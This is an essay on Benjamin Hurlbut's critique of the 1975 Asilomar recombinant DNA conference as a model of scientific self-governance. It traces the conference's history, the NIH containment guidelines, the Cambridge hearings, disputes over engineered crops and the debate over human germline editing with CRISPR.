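# Benjamin Hurlbut's critique of scientific self-governance on the Asilomar model

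## The 1975 Asilomar conference and how it became a model

In February 1975, about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. They agreed on safety conditions for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Scientists and policymakers have since treated the meeting as a model for governing new technologies, in which experts pause their work, meet by invitation, define the risks and write the first rules. J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that this Asilomar model lets scientists decide which questions the public may ask about a technology and when the law may regulate it.

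Hurlbut earned an undergraduate degree in classics at Stanford and a doctorate in the history of science at Harvard, then joined Arizona State University. In 2017 he became an associate professor in its School of Life Sciences and published *Experiments in Democracy*, a book on human embryo research and the politics of bioethics. His field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology, politics and law shape one another. He draws on its concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared, institutionally backed picture of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard originated the concept. She and Kim edited *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which includes Hurlbut's chapter on the legacy of Asilomar.

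### From a tumor virus to a moratorium

Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one of the conference's organizers, described a typical recombinant DNA experiment in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The researcher starts with a vector, a small piece of DNA that can replicate in a cell. The vector may come from a virus or be a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. An enzyme cuts the vector and leaves "sticky" ends. The researcher cuts DNA from another organism in the same way, the sticky ends pair up, and a second enzyme seals the joins. The researcher then puts the combined molecule into a living cell, the host, which copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies.

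Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, with no known effect on recipients' cancer rates. Berg's group also considered putting the hybrid DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plans at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg told *Discover* magazine that he was annoyed at first and told the caller to go to hell, then realized he could not know that the experiment was entirely safe. He postponed the *E. coli* part that fall.

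Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its rules, wrote the fullest history of what followed, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In his account, Berg arranged a first meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about 100 biomedical scientists discussed tumor viruses. The proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA. Five months later, Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen had spliced two plasmids together using a single cutting enzyme. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. On the last morning, the participants who had not yet left took about half an hour to vote to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. In it, the meeting's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a study committee.

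The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, and its members went further than the Gordon letter. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry. The second would link DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that replicates on its own. The committee also urged caution in splicing animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" early in 1975. The members conceded that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, since hardly any data existed. Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science according to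 the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Four days in February 1975

The phrase "involved scientists" largely determined who would attend. Berg drew up the final list. The invitees were people chosen by the session chairs, researchers doing or planning recombinant work, and experts on its hazards. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Journalists had to promise not to file stories until the meeting ended. The only policy participants were a handful of lawyers, including Maxine Singer's husband. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, Green recalls that a young molecular biologist, walking to dinner with him on the first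 evening, learned that he was a law professor and asked what he was doing there.

"Ethical and legal concerns" made up one of the program's five subject areas but got little time. The law professor Roger Dworkin, another of the invited lawyers, published an eyewitness account, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*. According to Dworkin (1978), policy had a short slot on Monday afternoon and no other until Wednesday night. When someone in the audience raised it in between, the chairs ignored the question or ruled it out of order. The only policy point that speakers made repeatedly was that they must avoid outside control.

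Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the conference explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings from discussion. The historian Charles Weiner, whom the campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes, described the resulting focus as "on the means, not the ends." The participants also didn't write rules for deliberately released organisms. In their final statement, they mentioned only that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture could bring serious problems in the longer term. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the statement, later regretted that no ecologists "with a global point of view" had attended.

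Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, objected to this arrangement in an open letter that reached the conference on Wednesday morning. The group argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

The scientists disagreed sharply. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared would become law. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without such categories. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge asked whether anyone in the audience believed the work carried no hazard. He then led a session on weakening the organisms so that they could not survive outside a laboratory, which gave the participants a way to restart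 research without first agreeing on how dangerous it was.

The lawyers spoke on Wednesday night. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Alexander Capron, a law professor, telling the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." He called that a social decision. Dworkin's talk, on who would pay if somebody got hurt, frightened them more. The organizers worked through most of the night on a statement and handed it out at 8:30 on Thursday morning, with a noon deadline. Speakers read amendments aloud too fast for others to write them down, and Lederberg complained of being "railroaded." Four or five people, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen, voted against the statement in the final show of hands. The NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules the next day.

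### Containment matched to estimated risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment meant both physical barriers, such as air locks, and biological ones, such as bacteria too delicate to live outside the laboratory.

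| Level | Estimated hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Easy to assess, expected to be slight | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign of much greater harm or spread | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, lowered air pressure, weakened hosts and vectors |
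| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

The pause ended for all experiments except a few, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The NIH spent the next sixteen months turning this outline into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, for work with the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12. EK1 meant the ordinary strain, which does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain weakened so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant a weakened strain that had also been tested in animals to confirm that it was weak enough.

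Suppose a researcher wanted to cut up all of a monkey's DNA and clone the fragments in *E. coli*. Nobody would know which genes were in the mixture, and primate tissue might harbor viruses able to infect people. The scientists at Asilomar had rated this experiment a moderate risk and called for a weakened host and vector. The 1976 guidelines required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 no one had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the second combination was possible, and few laboratories had P4 facilities. Once the researcher had isolated a single clone and shown that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement dropped to P2 with EK1.

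The inputs to this precise-looking grid were guesses, as the participants knew. In their statement, they described estimating risk as "difficult and intuitive at first." The grid also covers only how tightly to contain an organism that someone has already decided to make.

The 1976 rules drew on more than the work of the Asilomar scientists. NIH (1976) announced them as stricter than the conference's recommendations, and before issuing them Fredrickson took advice at a public meeting from consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The rules were not law, and the original version bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later agreed to require the scientists they funded to comply.

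### How the meeting became a precedent

Politicians at first resisted the outcome. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists had been making public policy in private, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plans. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, none of which passed. By then researchers had published more than 250 recombinant DNA studies without any sign of harm, and at the end of that year the NIH began to loosen its guidelines. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level.

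Asilomar became an attractive example because scientists had raised the alarm and restrained themselves, the feared disaster had not happened, and Congress had not intervened. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. But if the hazards never existed, a good safety record is not evidence that the rules worked, and Fredrickson himself wanted the conference judged without regard to the later absence of harm.

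People praised the meeting as a model from the start. Harold Green, a law professor, told the participants on the first day that they were setting a moral precedent for how science should deal with such issues. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that the meeting began an exceptional era in the public discussion of science policy. Berg repeated the claim in *Nature* in 2008 and stressed that scientists had raised the alarm, not politicians, religious groups or journalists. But he doubted that such a conference could happen again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

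Participants in a 25th-anniversary meeting in 2000 had similar doubts. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an excerpt from an opinion article, describes a consensus that the 1975 conference had succeeded only because its organizers deliberately limited it to questions of safety. On that view, excluding other questions made agreement possible, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the format for a dispute about more than safety.

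Even so, people kept using Asilomar as a model. Synthetic biologists, who design organisms from engineered genetic parts, used it as their reference point when they debated rules for governing themselves at a 2006 meeting in Berkeley. In 2010 climate researchers met at Asilomar itself to discuss voluntary guidelines for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Gene-editing researchers in 2015 and AI researchers in 2017 also drew on the precedent.

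### The earlier critics

Criticism of the conference is nearly as old as the praise. Sheldon Krimsky, in his history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), both faulted the scientists for reducing a broad social controversy to a technical problem of laboratory hazards. Dworkin, who attended the conference, had made the same criticism before either of them.

Dworkin objected to Asilomar as an institution, not to the organizers' conduct. They had delayed their own work and let the press in, and he doubted that any of them had benefited. The conference reminded him of a colonial New England town meeting of molecular biologists, in which the selectmen proposed and the townspeople ratified. Its near-unanimity meant little, because the strongest opponents had stayed away. It had no power to bind anyone, and Dworkin thought that giving such a body legal power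 would be a serious mistake, because decisions about science are social decisions that also depend on economics and ethics, and scientists who set the rules for scientists can never escape the charge of being foxes guarding the chicken coop.

Dworkin also thought that the conference, though early, had come too late. By February 1975 the technique existed and had excited everyone, so nobody raised the question of whether to allow the research at all. He thought society needed an institution that could anticipate problems before events closed off the options. His opening lines stated the premise behind this view, that conventional legal institutions cannot cope with rapid scientific advance because they learn of new developments only after the fact. Dworkin took that as a plain description of how law and science work, whereas Hurlbut treats it as part of what Asilomar taught people to believe.

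## Hurlbut's argument step by step

Hurlbut set out his argument in his 2015 chapter, *Remembering the Future*, and returned to it for the conference's fiftieth anniversary in *Taking responsibility*, a 2025 essay for the journal *Science*. In the essay, he wrote that the meeting's legacy is its approach to self-governance rather than its particular rules. He wrote that people treat Asilomar as a lesson in steering between technological risk and the combination of public reaction and overregulation, a view that makes the public one of the dangers.

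In 2015 he also wrote two pieces with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison: *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, in the *Guardian*, and *CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Much of the detail below comes from these pieces, and credit for it belongs to all three authors.

The argument has five steps, and each supplies what the next one needs.

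| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists announce a new power and claim the duty to judge it | A new technique and its inventors' worries | Authority to call a meeting and choose who attends |
| They frame the problem as hazards they can assess | That authority and their own expertise | A ranking of physical risks |
| They rule out or postpone other questions | The ranking and a deadline | Agreement among experts |
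| They ask the public to learn and defer, and describe law as late | The experts' agreement | Rules that researchers write, and freedom to continue |
| People remember the episode as a success | No disaster and no legislation | A precedent for the next technology |

### Claiming the duty and choosing the hazards

David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organizers, opened the 1975 conference. According to Fredrickson, he told the participants that if they could not reach consensus, they had no one else to turn to. Congress, the courts and the public health agencies all existed, so Baltimore was making a claim about who ought to decide.

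The blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) uses speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things, to explain how such a claim can take hold. Before anyone could impose restraint on them, the scientists promised to work only with containment. The NIH then turned the promise into official guidelines, so a commitment by people with no public authority became a rule for their field. The post also credits the scientists with the system of biosafety levels that laboratories still use. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut credit the organizers with intelligence, expertise and a strong sense of social responsibility, and don't accuse them of bad faith. They say the organizers lacked a diversity of viewpoints.

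Framing means deciding what a problem is about, and therefore which questions and people count. *CRISPR Democracy* examines Berg's later claim that the conference let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health." According to the paper, this claim assumes that geneticists have a right to push research to its limits and that only technically defined risks can justify restraint.

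The conference record fits this reading. One working group listed three ways bacteria carrying animal DNA might do harm. The foreign gene could make a toxin, it could make the bacterium more virulent or able to live in new places, or the DNA could get into the cells of a plant or animal. All three are biological accidents, and the list did not include who would own the organisms or profit from them.

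The scientists of 1975 chose a problem that they could hope to control in their own laboratories, but they did not already understand it. They were experts on DNA, and the feared hazard was infection. When Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that could cause epidemics, they rather sheepishly admitted to having had too little. The authors are therefore too generous to these scientists when they say that scientists narrow the questions to the risks they know best.

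### The questions left out

Jasanoff and colleagues argue that leaving out deliberate release, biosecurity and human genetic engineering helped the participants agree. In *CRISPR Democracy* they add that the meeting left out intellectual property, the difference between laboratory and industrial scale, and the effects on farmers and consumers.

At least for human genetic engineering, these questions could have been foreseen in 1975. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, describes a widely read 1972 book on the ethics of the new genetics. Alexander Capron, later one of the lawyers at Asilomar, contributed to it. A year earlier, Leon Kass, who worked on science policy at the National Academy of Sciences, had called in *Science* for political control of research. Fredrickson reports that Berg and Kass had dined at Maxine Singer's home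 in 1970 and afterwards exchanged letters about their conversation. Berg, the chief organizer of Asilomar, had therefore encountered the ethical questions years before they were excluded from the conference.

Defenders reply that the short agenda made agreement possible, and the 2025 anniversary conference gives them some support. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, including artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous organizations, and they discussed topics from bioweapons to AI. The conference produced 27 "entreaties," each needing support from only 10% of participants. As Making Science Public points out, nobody who signed one promised to do anything, so regulators had no commitment to turn into rules. The comparison is rough, since the 2025 participants had no moratorium to lift and did not have to agree on a single position.

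Hurlbut can answer that people who all want the research to continue will agree easily, and that their agreement does not bind anyone they left out. The trade-off remains, because the participants had to settle laboratory safety by Thursday noon and could not also have settled whether to redesign human beings. His point is stronger about what came next, because the scientists lifted the moratorium without first finding another forum for the questions they had postponed.

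### Asking the public to learn and the law to wait

Once experts have agreed, they can dismiss dissent as proof that the public does not understand the science. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut contend that scientists do this. In their view, studies of technical controversies show instead that opponents usually have different ideas about how to live with a technology.

In a 1985 article that Green discusses, Maxine Singer wrote that most lawyers and judges could not deal adequately with technical issues because they had decided at school to stop learning science. She suggested adding science questions to the law school admission test. Green observed that writers on the subject had given almost no attention to the opposite remedy, helping scientists adapt to the legal system.

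Such proposals assume, as Dworkin did, that law always arrives after the science. The University of Oxford described this view as widely accepted when it announced its Clarendon Law Lectures for 2025–26. STS scholars call it the law lag and regard it as a political claim presented as fact. If law can only arrive late, scientists have to write the first rules, and a legislator who acts early looks premature.

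The events of 1975 give good reason to doubt that law in fact lagged behind science (the "law lag"). Dworkin frightened the scientists on Wednesday night by describing injury claims, workers' compensation and workplace safety law, all of which already applied to their laboratories. He later wrote that lawyers would have found his talk elementary. Still, liability law mostly applies after somebody is hurt.

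Scientists can use the idea of a law lag to ask for time, but it does not always help them, because politicians can also use it to demand a law. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of biotechnology around Boston, quotes an ordinance that the city councilor Raymond Flynn introduced in the early 1980s. In its preamble, Flynn argued for regulating commercial laboratories on the grounds that recombinant DNA had far outpaced the government's ability to enact safeguards.

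### Cambridge intervenes

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the hardest case for Hurlbut to fit into his account, because an elected council stopped the research there. In February 1976 Harvard placed a short notice in the classified pages of a local newspaper about a plan to "renovate" laboratory space, without mentioning recombinant DNA. In June a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who called public hearings. A protester's sign in the packed hearing room read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

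The council used its ordinary public health powers to impose a three-month moratorium. It also created the Cambridge Experimental Review Board, whose members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor, neighborhood leaders and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. In January 1977 the board recommended that research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory workers. The city then passed an ordinance that banned work at P4, the strictest containment level, and set up its own biohazards committee. Baltimore wrote to the MIT provost that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that the ordinance forbade research the NIH allowed.

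Legislatures in New York, California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania also held hearings, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area that had passed their own rules by 2024. The scientists at Asilomar did not decide when these states and communities could make law.

Hurlbut can reply that citizens had to force their way into a decision that scientists had already framed. The review board declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit. But the residents changed the framing. The NIH guidelines treated the hazard as a matter for laboratories, whereas Vellucci and his allies talked about old sewers, crowded housing and a daycare center near the proposed exhaust vents, making it a question of municipal health and of who should bear the risk.

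Most of the residents' questions were nonetheless about safety. They asked what would happen if something spilled and where the waste would go. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut write that the conference ignored the questions that mattered most to the wider public. In Cambridge, though, the most important question was close to the one the scientists had discussed, and the residents mainly objected to letting the scientists answer it alone.

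The Cambridge case also weakens the common defense that self-governance spared science from harmful laws. *Pathogen Security*, an article on biosecurity policy, credits the scientists of 1975 with avoiding restrictive legislation and praises guidelines as easier to update. Yet the densest cluster of biotechnology in the world developed under local law. Biogen, a company whose founders included Harvard and MIT scientists, chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because "the battle" had already been fought there and neighboring towns were unpredictable. It also worked with the city to revive the recombinant DNA ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978. Scheffler notes that critics of Asilomar, including Susan Wright, had assumed just as readily as its admirers that light regulation suited scientists.

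### Remembering a success

Some people who lived through the controversy thought it had gone badly. According to Distillations, Berg told a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous," and Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response." Later accounts are more favorable. *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, a teaching module from the Federation of American Scientists, says that the scientists earned the public's trust and avoided legislation. In his lecture slides, *Asilomar*, Baltimore (2017) called the meeting a landmark in scientists' social responsibility and asked what it shows about handling future events in biomedicine.

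Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut call this version "Asilomar-in-memory," a myth that people use in place of the history. It serves as a justification for repeating Asilomar. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* treats "Asilomar" as the name of a type of process and counts at least two so far, with several other contenders.

The memory of Asilomar is less uniform than this suggests. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, who led the planning of the 2025 meeting, described three competing stories in his welcome address: Asilomar as a model of ethical self-governance, as a needless disruption of research, and as elitist and exclusionary. Matthew Paskins, who reviewed *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, similarly found that the editors did not make clear how deeply or widely a society has to share a sociotechnical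 imaginary. Hurlbut's argument can still hold, because it requires only that the people who organize the next meeting remember the last one as a success.

The defenders' best evidence that Asilomar succeeded is the absence of any recorded harm to public health. This evidence bears on laboratory accidents, which Hurlbut does not claim the scientists handled badly. It also did not end local concern. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said that the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president still sampled water from nearby sewer drains and answered pointed questions from city officials. Even if Asilomar succeeded, its approach may not work for another technology. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, attributes the success of the 1970s ban to a specific two-step containment strategy and argues that scientists cannot apply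 that strategy to human genome editing.

### Engineered crops, from exclusion to lawsuits

The deliberate release of engineered organisms illustrates all five steps. The scientists at Asilomar had claimed the task of judging recombinant DNA, and they pictured the danger as an escape, such as a bacterium with a cancer gene settling in the human gut. Containment reduces that danger, but it doesn't work for a crop, which is useful only outside the laboratory.

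*CRISPR Democracy* states that the participants did not take up deliberate release because they felt unable to assess or manage its risks reliably. The NIH guidelines of 1976 then prohibited it. The prohibition was cautious, and it postponed the question of release without settling who would eventually answer it.

A few years later, scientists on the NIH's advisory committee tried to end the prohibition without asking for an environmental impact assessment. According to Jasanoff and colleagues, the scientists considered the matter purely technical. Activists sued to make the government follow environmental law that already existed and that the scientists were late in complying with. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), which concerned a field test of engineered bacteria, Judge John Sirica ruled against the NIH, and an appeals court upheld part of his decision the next year.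 Maxine Singer quoted the judge's short description of recombinant DNA and asked whether his training qualified him to write it. Green noted that she did not criticize the substance of the description.

American policymakers took it for granted that engineered crops were safe. The Reagan administration regulated the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and largely did not regulate the process itself. When companies sold the crops abroad, protesters destroyed test plots, consumers organized boycotts, governments restricted imports from the United States, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut interpret these events as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded.

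The argument is strong as far as the lawsuits, where the same advisory committee tried to lift a ban it had inherited. It is weaker for the trade disputes, which came two decades later, were fiercest outside the United States, and were partly about corporate power and food imports. Nobody had yet engineered a crop plant in 1975, and it is hard to see what the participants could have said to prevent a boycott in the 1990s. The authors offer a partial answer: Americans dominated the meeting and no one came from the developing world, so the people who later objected had never had a say. They also want societies to revisit such decisions as experience accumulates, which would not have required anyone in 1975 to foresee the later disputes.

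### Does the model breed distrust?

In the *Science* essay, Hurlbut claims that self-governance may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust." The 1970s do not fit that order well, because distrust came first and acquiescence followed. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public when they had alarmed it. Newspapers that had paid little attention ran scare headlines, and Senator Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. Fredrickson counts half a decade of recrimination before relations recovered.

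Hurlbut could say that he means acquiescence by Congress, which never passed a law, and that the distrust surfaced in later controversies. This would save the claim but make it hard to test, because almost any later dispute about biology would count as evidence for it.

*CRISPR Democracy* offers four pieces of evidence, of which Kennedy's complaint about policy made in private is the most closely connected to the conference. Under the threat of legislation, the NIH then added a few public-interest representatives to its advisory committee, though the authors doubt that these token members affected policy. In this case, it is plausible that the closed meeting led to the complaint and that the complaint led the NIH to add the representatives.

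The later evidence is weaker. When the Human Genome Project began, James Watson, its first director, set aside money for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. The authors call this a defensive move. But Watson's stated reason was that delay might be used as evidence that he was "a closet eugenicist." Public fear of eugenics is much older than Asilomar and would have worried him even if the conference had never taken place. The fight over human embryonic stem cells came around the turn of the century, after which the National Academies called for special oversight committees at every institution doing the work. Many opponents objected to destroying embryos and would have done so however molecular biologists had behaved in 1975.

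The four episodes do support a more modest claim, which the three authors also make. Scientists repeatedly had to add new layers of oversight, so self-governance on its own did not produce lasting trust. To show that it produced distrust, Hurlbut would have to rule out other causes, including the obvious one that leading scientists had announced that their own work might be dangerous. A more open conference would have spread the same warning. When the biotechnology company Genetics Institute wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge, an alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel if the research had frightened scientists five years earlier.

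Somerville and Cambridge allow a rough comparison. Somerville had never debated recombinant DNA. In 1981 about 200 residents came to discuss the proposed laboratory, the aldermen refused to issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. Mark Ptashne, one of its founders, had tried to reassure people by offering to swallow anything the laboratory made. In Cambridge, which had held hearings and written rules, no citizens came to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982. Hurlbut's argument would predict this difference. But only two years earlier, a former member of the Cambridge review board had told the city that she and her neighbors were "very, very frightened," and by 1982 Biogen was promising jobs and tax revenue to a city that had lost much of its industry. Some fear remained despite the hearings and the promised economic benefits. When a fire alarm went off by mistake at Biogen, the Cambridge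 Fire Department would not enter the building because of what might be inside.

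## The argument applied to human gene editing

CRISPR-Cas9 cuts DNA at a site the researcher chooses, in almost any species. It is expected to be cheaper, faster and more accurate than older recombinant DNA techniques. A patient's children do not inherit edits to the patient's somatic (nonreproductive) cells. Germline editing alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, and later generations can inherit the change. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human genome editing* explains that researchers discard embryos edited only for laboratory study. The dispute is mainly about transferring an edited embryo to a uterus to produce a child.

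The Asilomar organizers kept human genetic engineering off the agenda in 1975. Forty years later, CRISPR made it practical, and two of those organizers helped start the new debate.

### Napa and the first summit

In January 2015 a group of biologists and ethicists, including Paul Berg and David Baltimore, met at a retreat in Napa, California. They had heard rumors, later confirmed, that researchers in China were trying CRISPR on human embryos. In a March article in *Science*, quoted by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019), they sought to "strongly discourage" any clinical use of germline editing, even in countries with lax rules, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. In May the US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine announced an international summit for that December and invoked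 Asilomar as a precedent. Finneran (2019), in an editor's column, recalls that the summit was controversial before it met.

In *Limits of Responsibility*, Hurlbut (2015) noted that the Napa group had called themselves "interested stakeholders" who wished to "initiate an informed discussion." On his account, the group thought the ethical discussion had become urgent because the technique now existed, so progress in the laboratory determined when the ethics would be discussed. Hurlbut still held this view ten years later, when he told ASU News (*ASU to co-host international summit on genome editing*, 2025) that he hoped to get away from ethical debate that is "merely reactive to the technological development of the day."

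Both the discussion and the lawmaking had started long before Napa. *Human Genome Editing*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries, which found that 25 banned heritable editing by law and four more banned it in guidelines. The United States had no explicit ban, but Congress later blocked federal regulators from reviewing proposals for clinical trials. Germline editing is therefore a good counterexample to the law lag, since many legislatures banned it before anyone could do it. These bans are also awkward for Hurlbut, because the legislatures did not wait for scientists to tell them when to act.

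The summit organizers' closing statement set two conditions for any clinical use of germline editing. Researchers would have to resolve the questions of safety and efficacy, and there had to be "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The second condition goes well beyond anything the scientists of 1975 had accepted, but the organizers did not say how to measure such a consensus or who would declare that it existed.

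### What the four themes would change

Before the summit met, Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut had published *CRISPR Democracy*, which proposed four themes for a more democratic process.

"Whose futures?" starts by observing that technologies change what people regard as normal. Prenatal testing let parents avoid the birth of a seriously ill child, and disability rights groups feared that their members would come to be seen as accidents who should never have been born. The authors compare the arrival of CRISPR to a moment of constitutional change, when a society considers several possible futures. They object to treating embryo editing as inevitable, as the geneticist Craig Venter did when he called it a question of "when, not if." Under their approach, people from outside biology would help set the agenda, and refusing the technology would be one of the options.

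"Whose risks?" concerns who benefits and who pays. Thirty-five years after the company Genentech made insulin with recombinant DNA, some Americans still could not afford it. The University of California, Berkeley, and the Broad Institute were preparing to fight over CRISPR patents that might be worth more than a billion dollars in royalties. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the 1975 Asilomar meeting, that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks the scientists' attempt to govern themselves would have looked self-serving if this had come out. Under the "Whose risks?" theme, a public body would ask whose illnesses a technology will treat, and at what price, before companies sell it. The NIH could also override patents on inventions it has funded, a power it had never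 used.

The authors criticized the academies' plan to win public support by citing past successes, consulting stakeholders and setting up several layers of committees. They compared trust in science to political power, which politicians have to renew at every election. Scientists who make rules for society would likewise have to keep returning to the public, and one successful meeting would not be enough. The summit's organizers went some way toward this. Their closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing*, said that the question should be revisited regularly and called for an ongoing forum. However, they asked the national academies to create the forum, so the same institutions would still have hosted it.

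"Provisionality" means treating early decisions as open to revision. The authors borrowed a procedure from a 1996 National Research Council report, in which analysts study a risk, a wider group discusses whether they studied the right one, and the analysts start again with better questions. Most public consultations happen only once, on terms the organizers have already set. The authors cite a 2011 German debate about testing embryos before implantation as an example of a better result. Eleven members of the national Ethics Council wanted to ban the procedure, while thirteen would allow it under tight restrictions, and parliament sided with the thirteen.

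The German case shows that a deliberation can consider refusal and still end in a decision. *CRISPR Democracy* is much less definite about who would decide on CRISPR. It calls for conversations "for as long as it takes to build new norms," which gives a regulator no way to know when those conversations are finished.

### The births of 2018

On November 25, 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had used CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls. He Jiankui had targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, to make the children resistant to infection. The second international summit was about to open in Hong Kong, and its organizers had invited him to speak without knowing about the experiment.

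Baltimore, who chaired that summit, and the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, another member of the organizing committee, describe it in a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025). A few committee members questioned He Jiankui privately, concluded that he had acted irresponsibly, and let him speak anyway in the interest of openness. More than a million people watched online. Baltimore then condemned the experiment from the lectern, saying, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

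Many scientists nonetheless blame He Jiankui alone. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge call him a rogue scientist, and so does Greely, who thinks he violated a strong global consensus. Good evidence supports this view. Neither of the 2015 conditions had been met, he worked in secret, and Chinese authorities accused him of fraud. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. *Human Genome Editing* qualifies Greely's claim, describing the national bans as a political consensus but noting that scientists disagreed about whether to seek a moratorium or a way forward.

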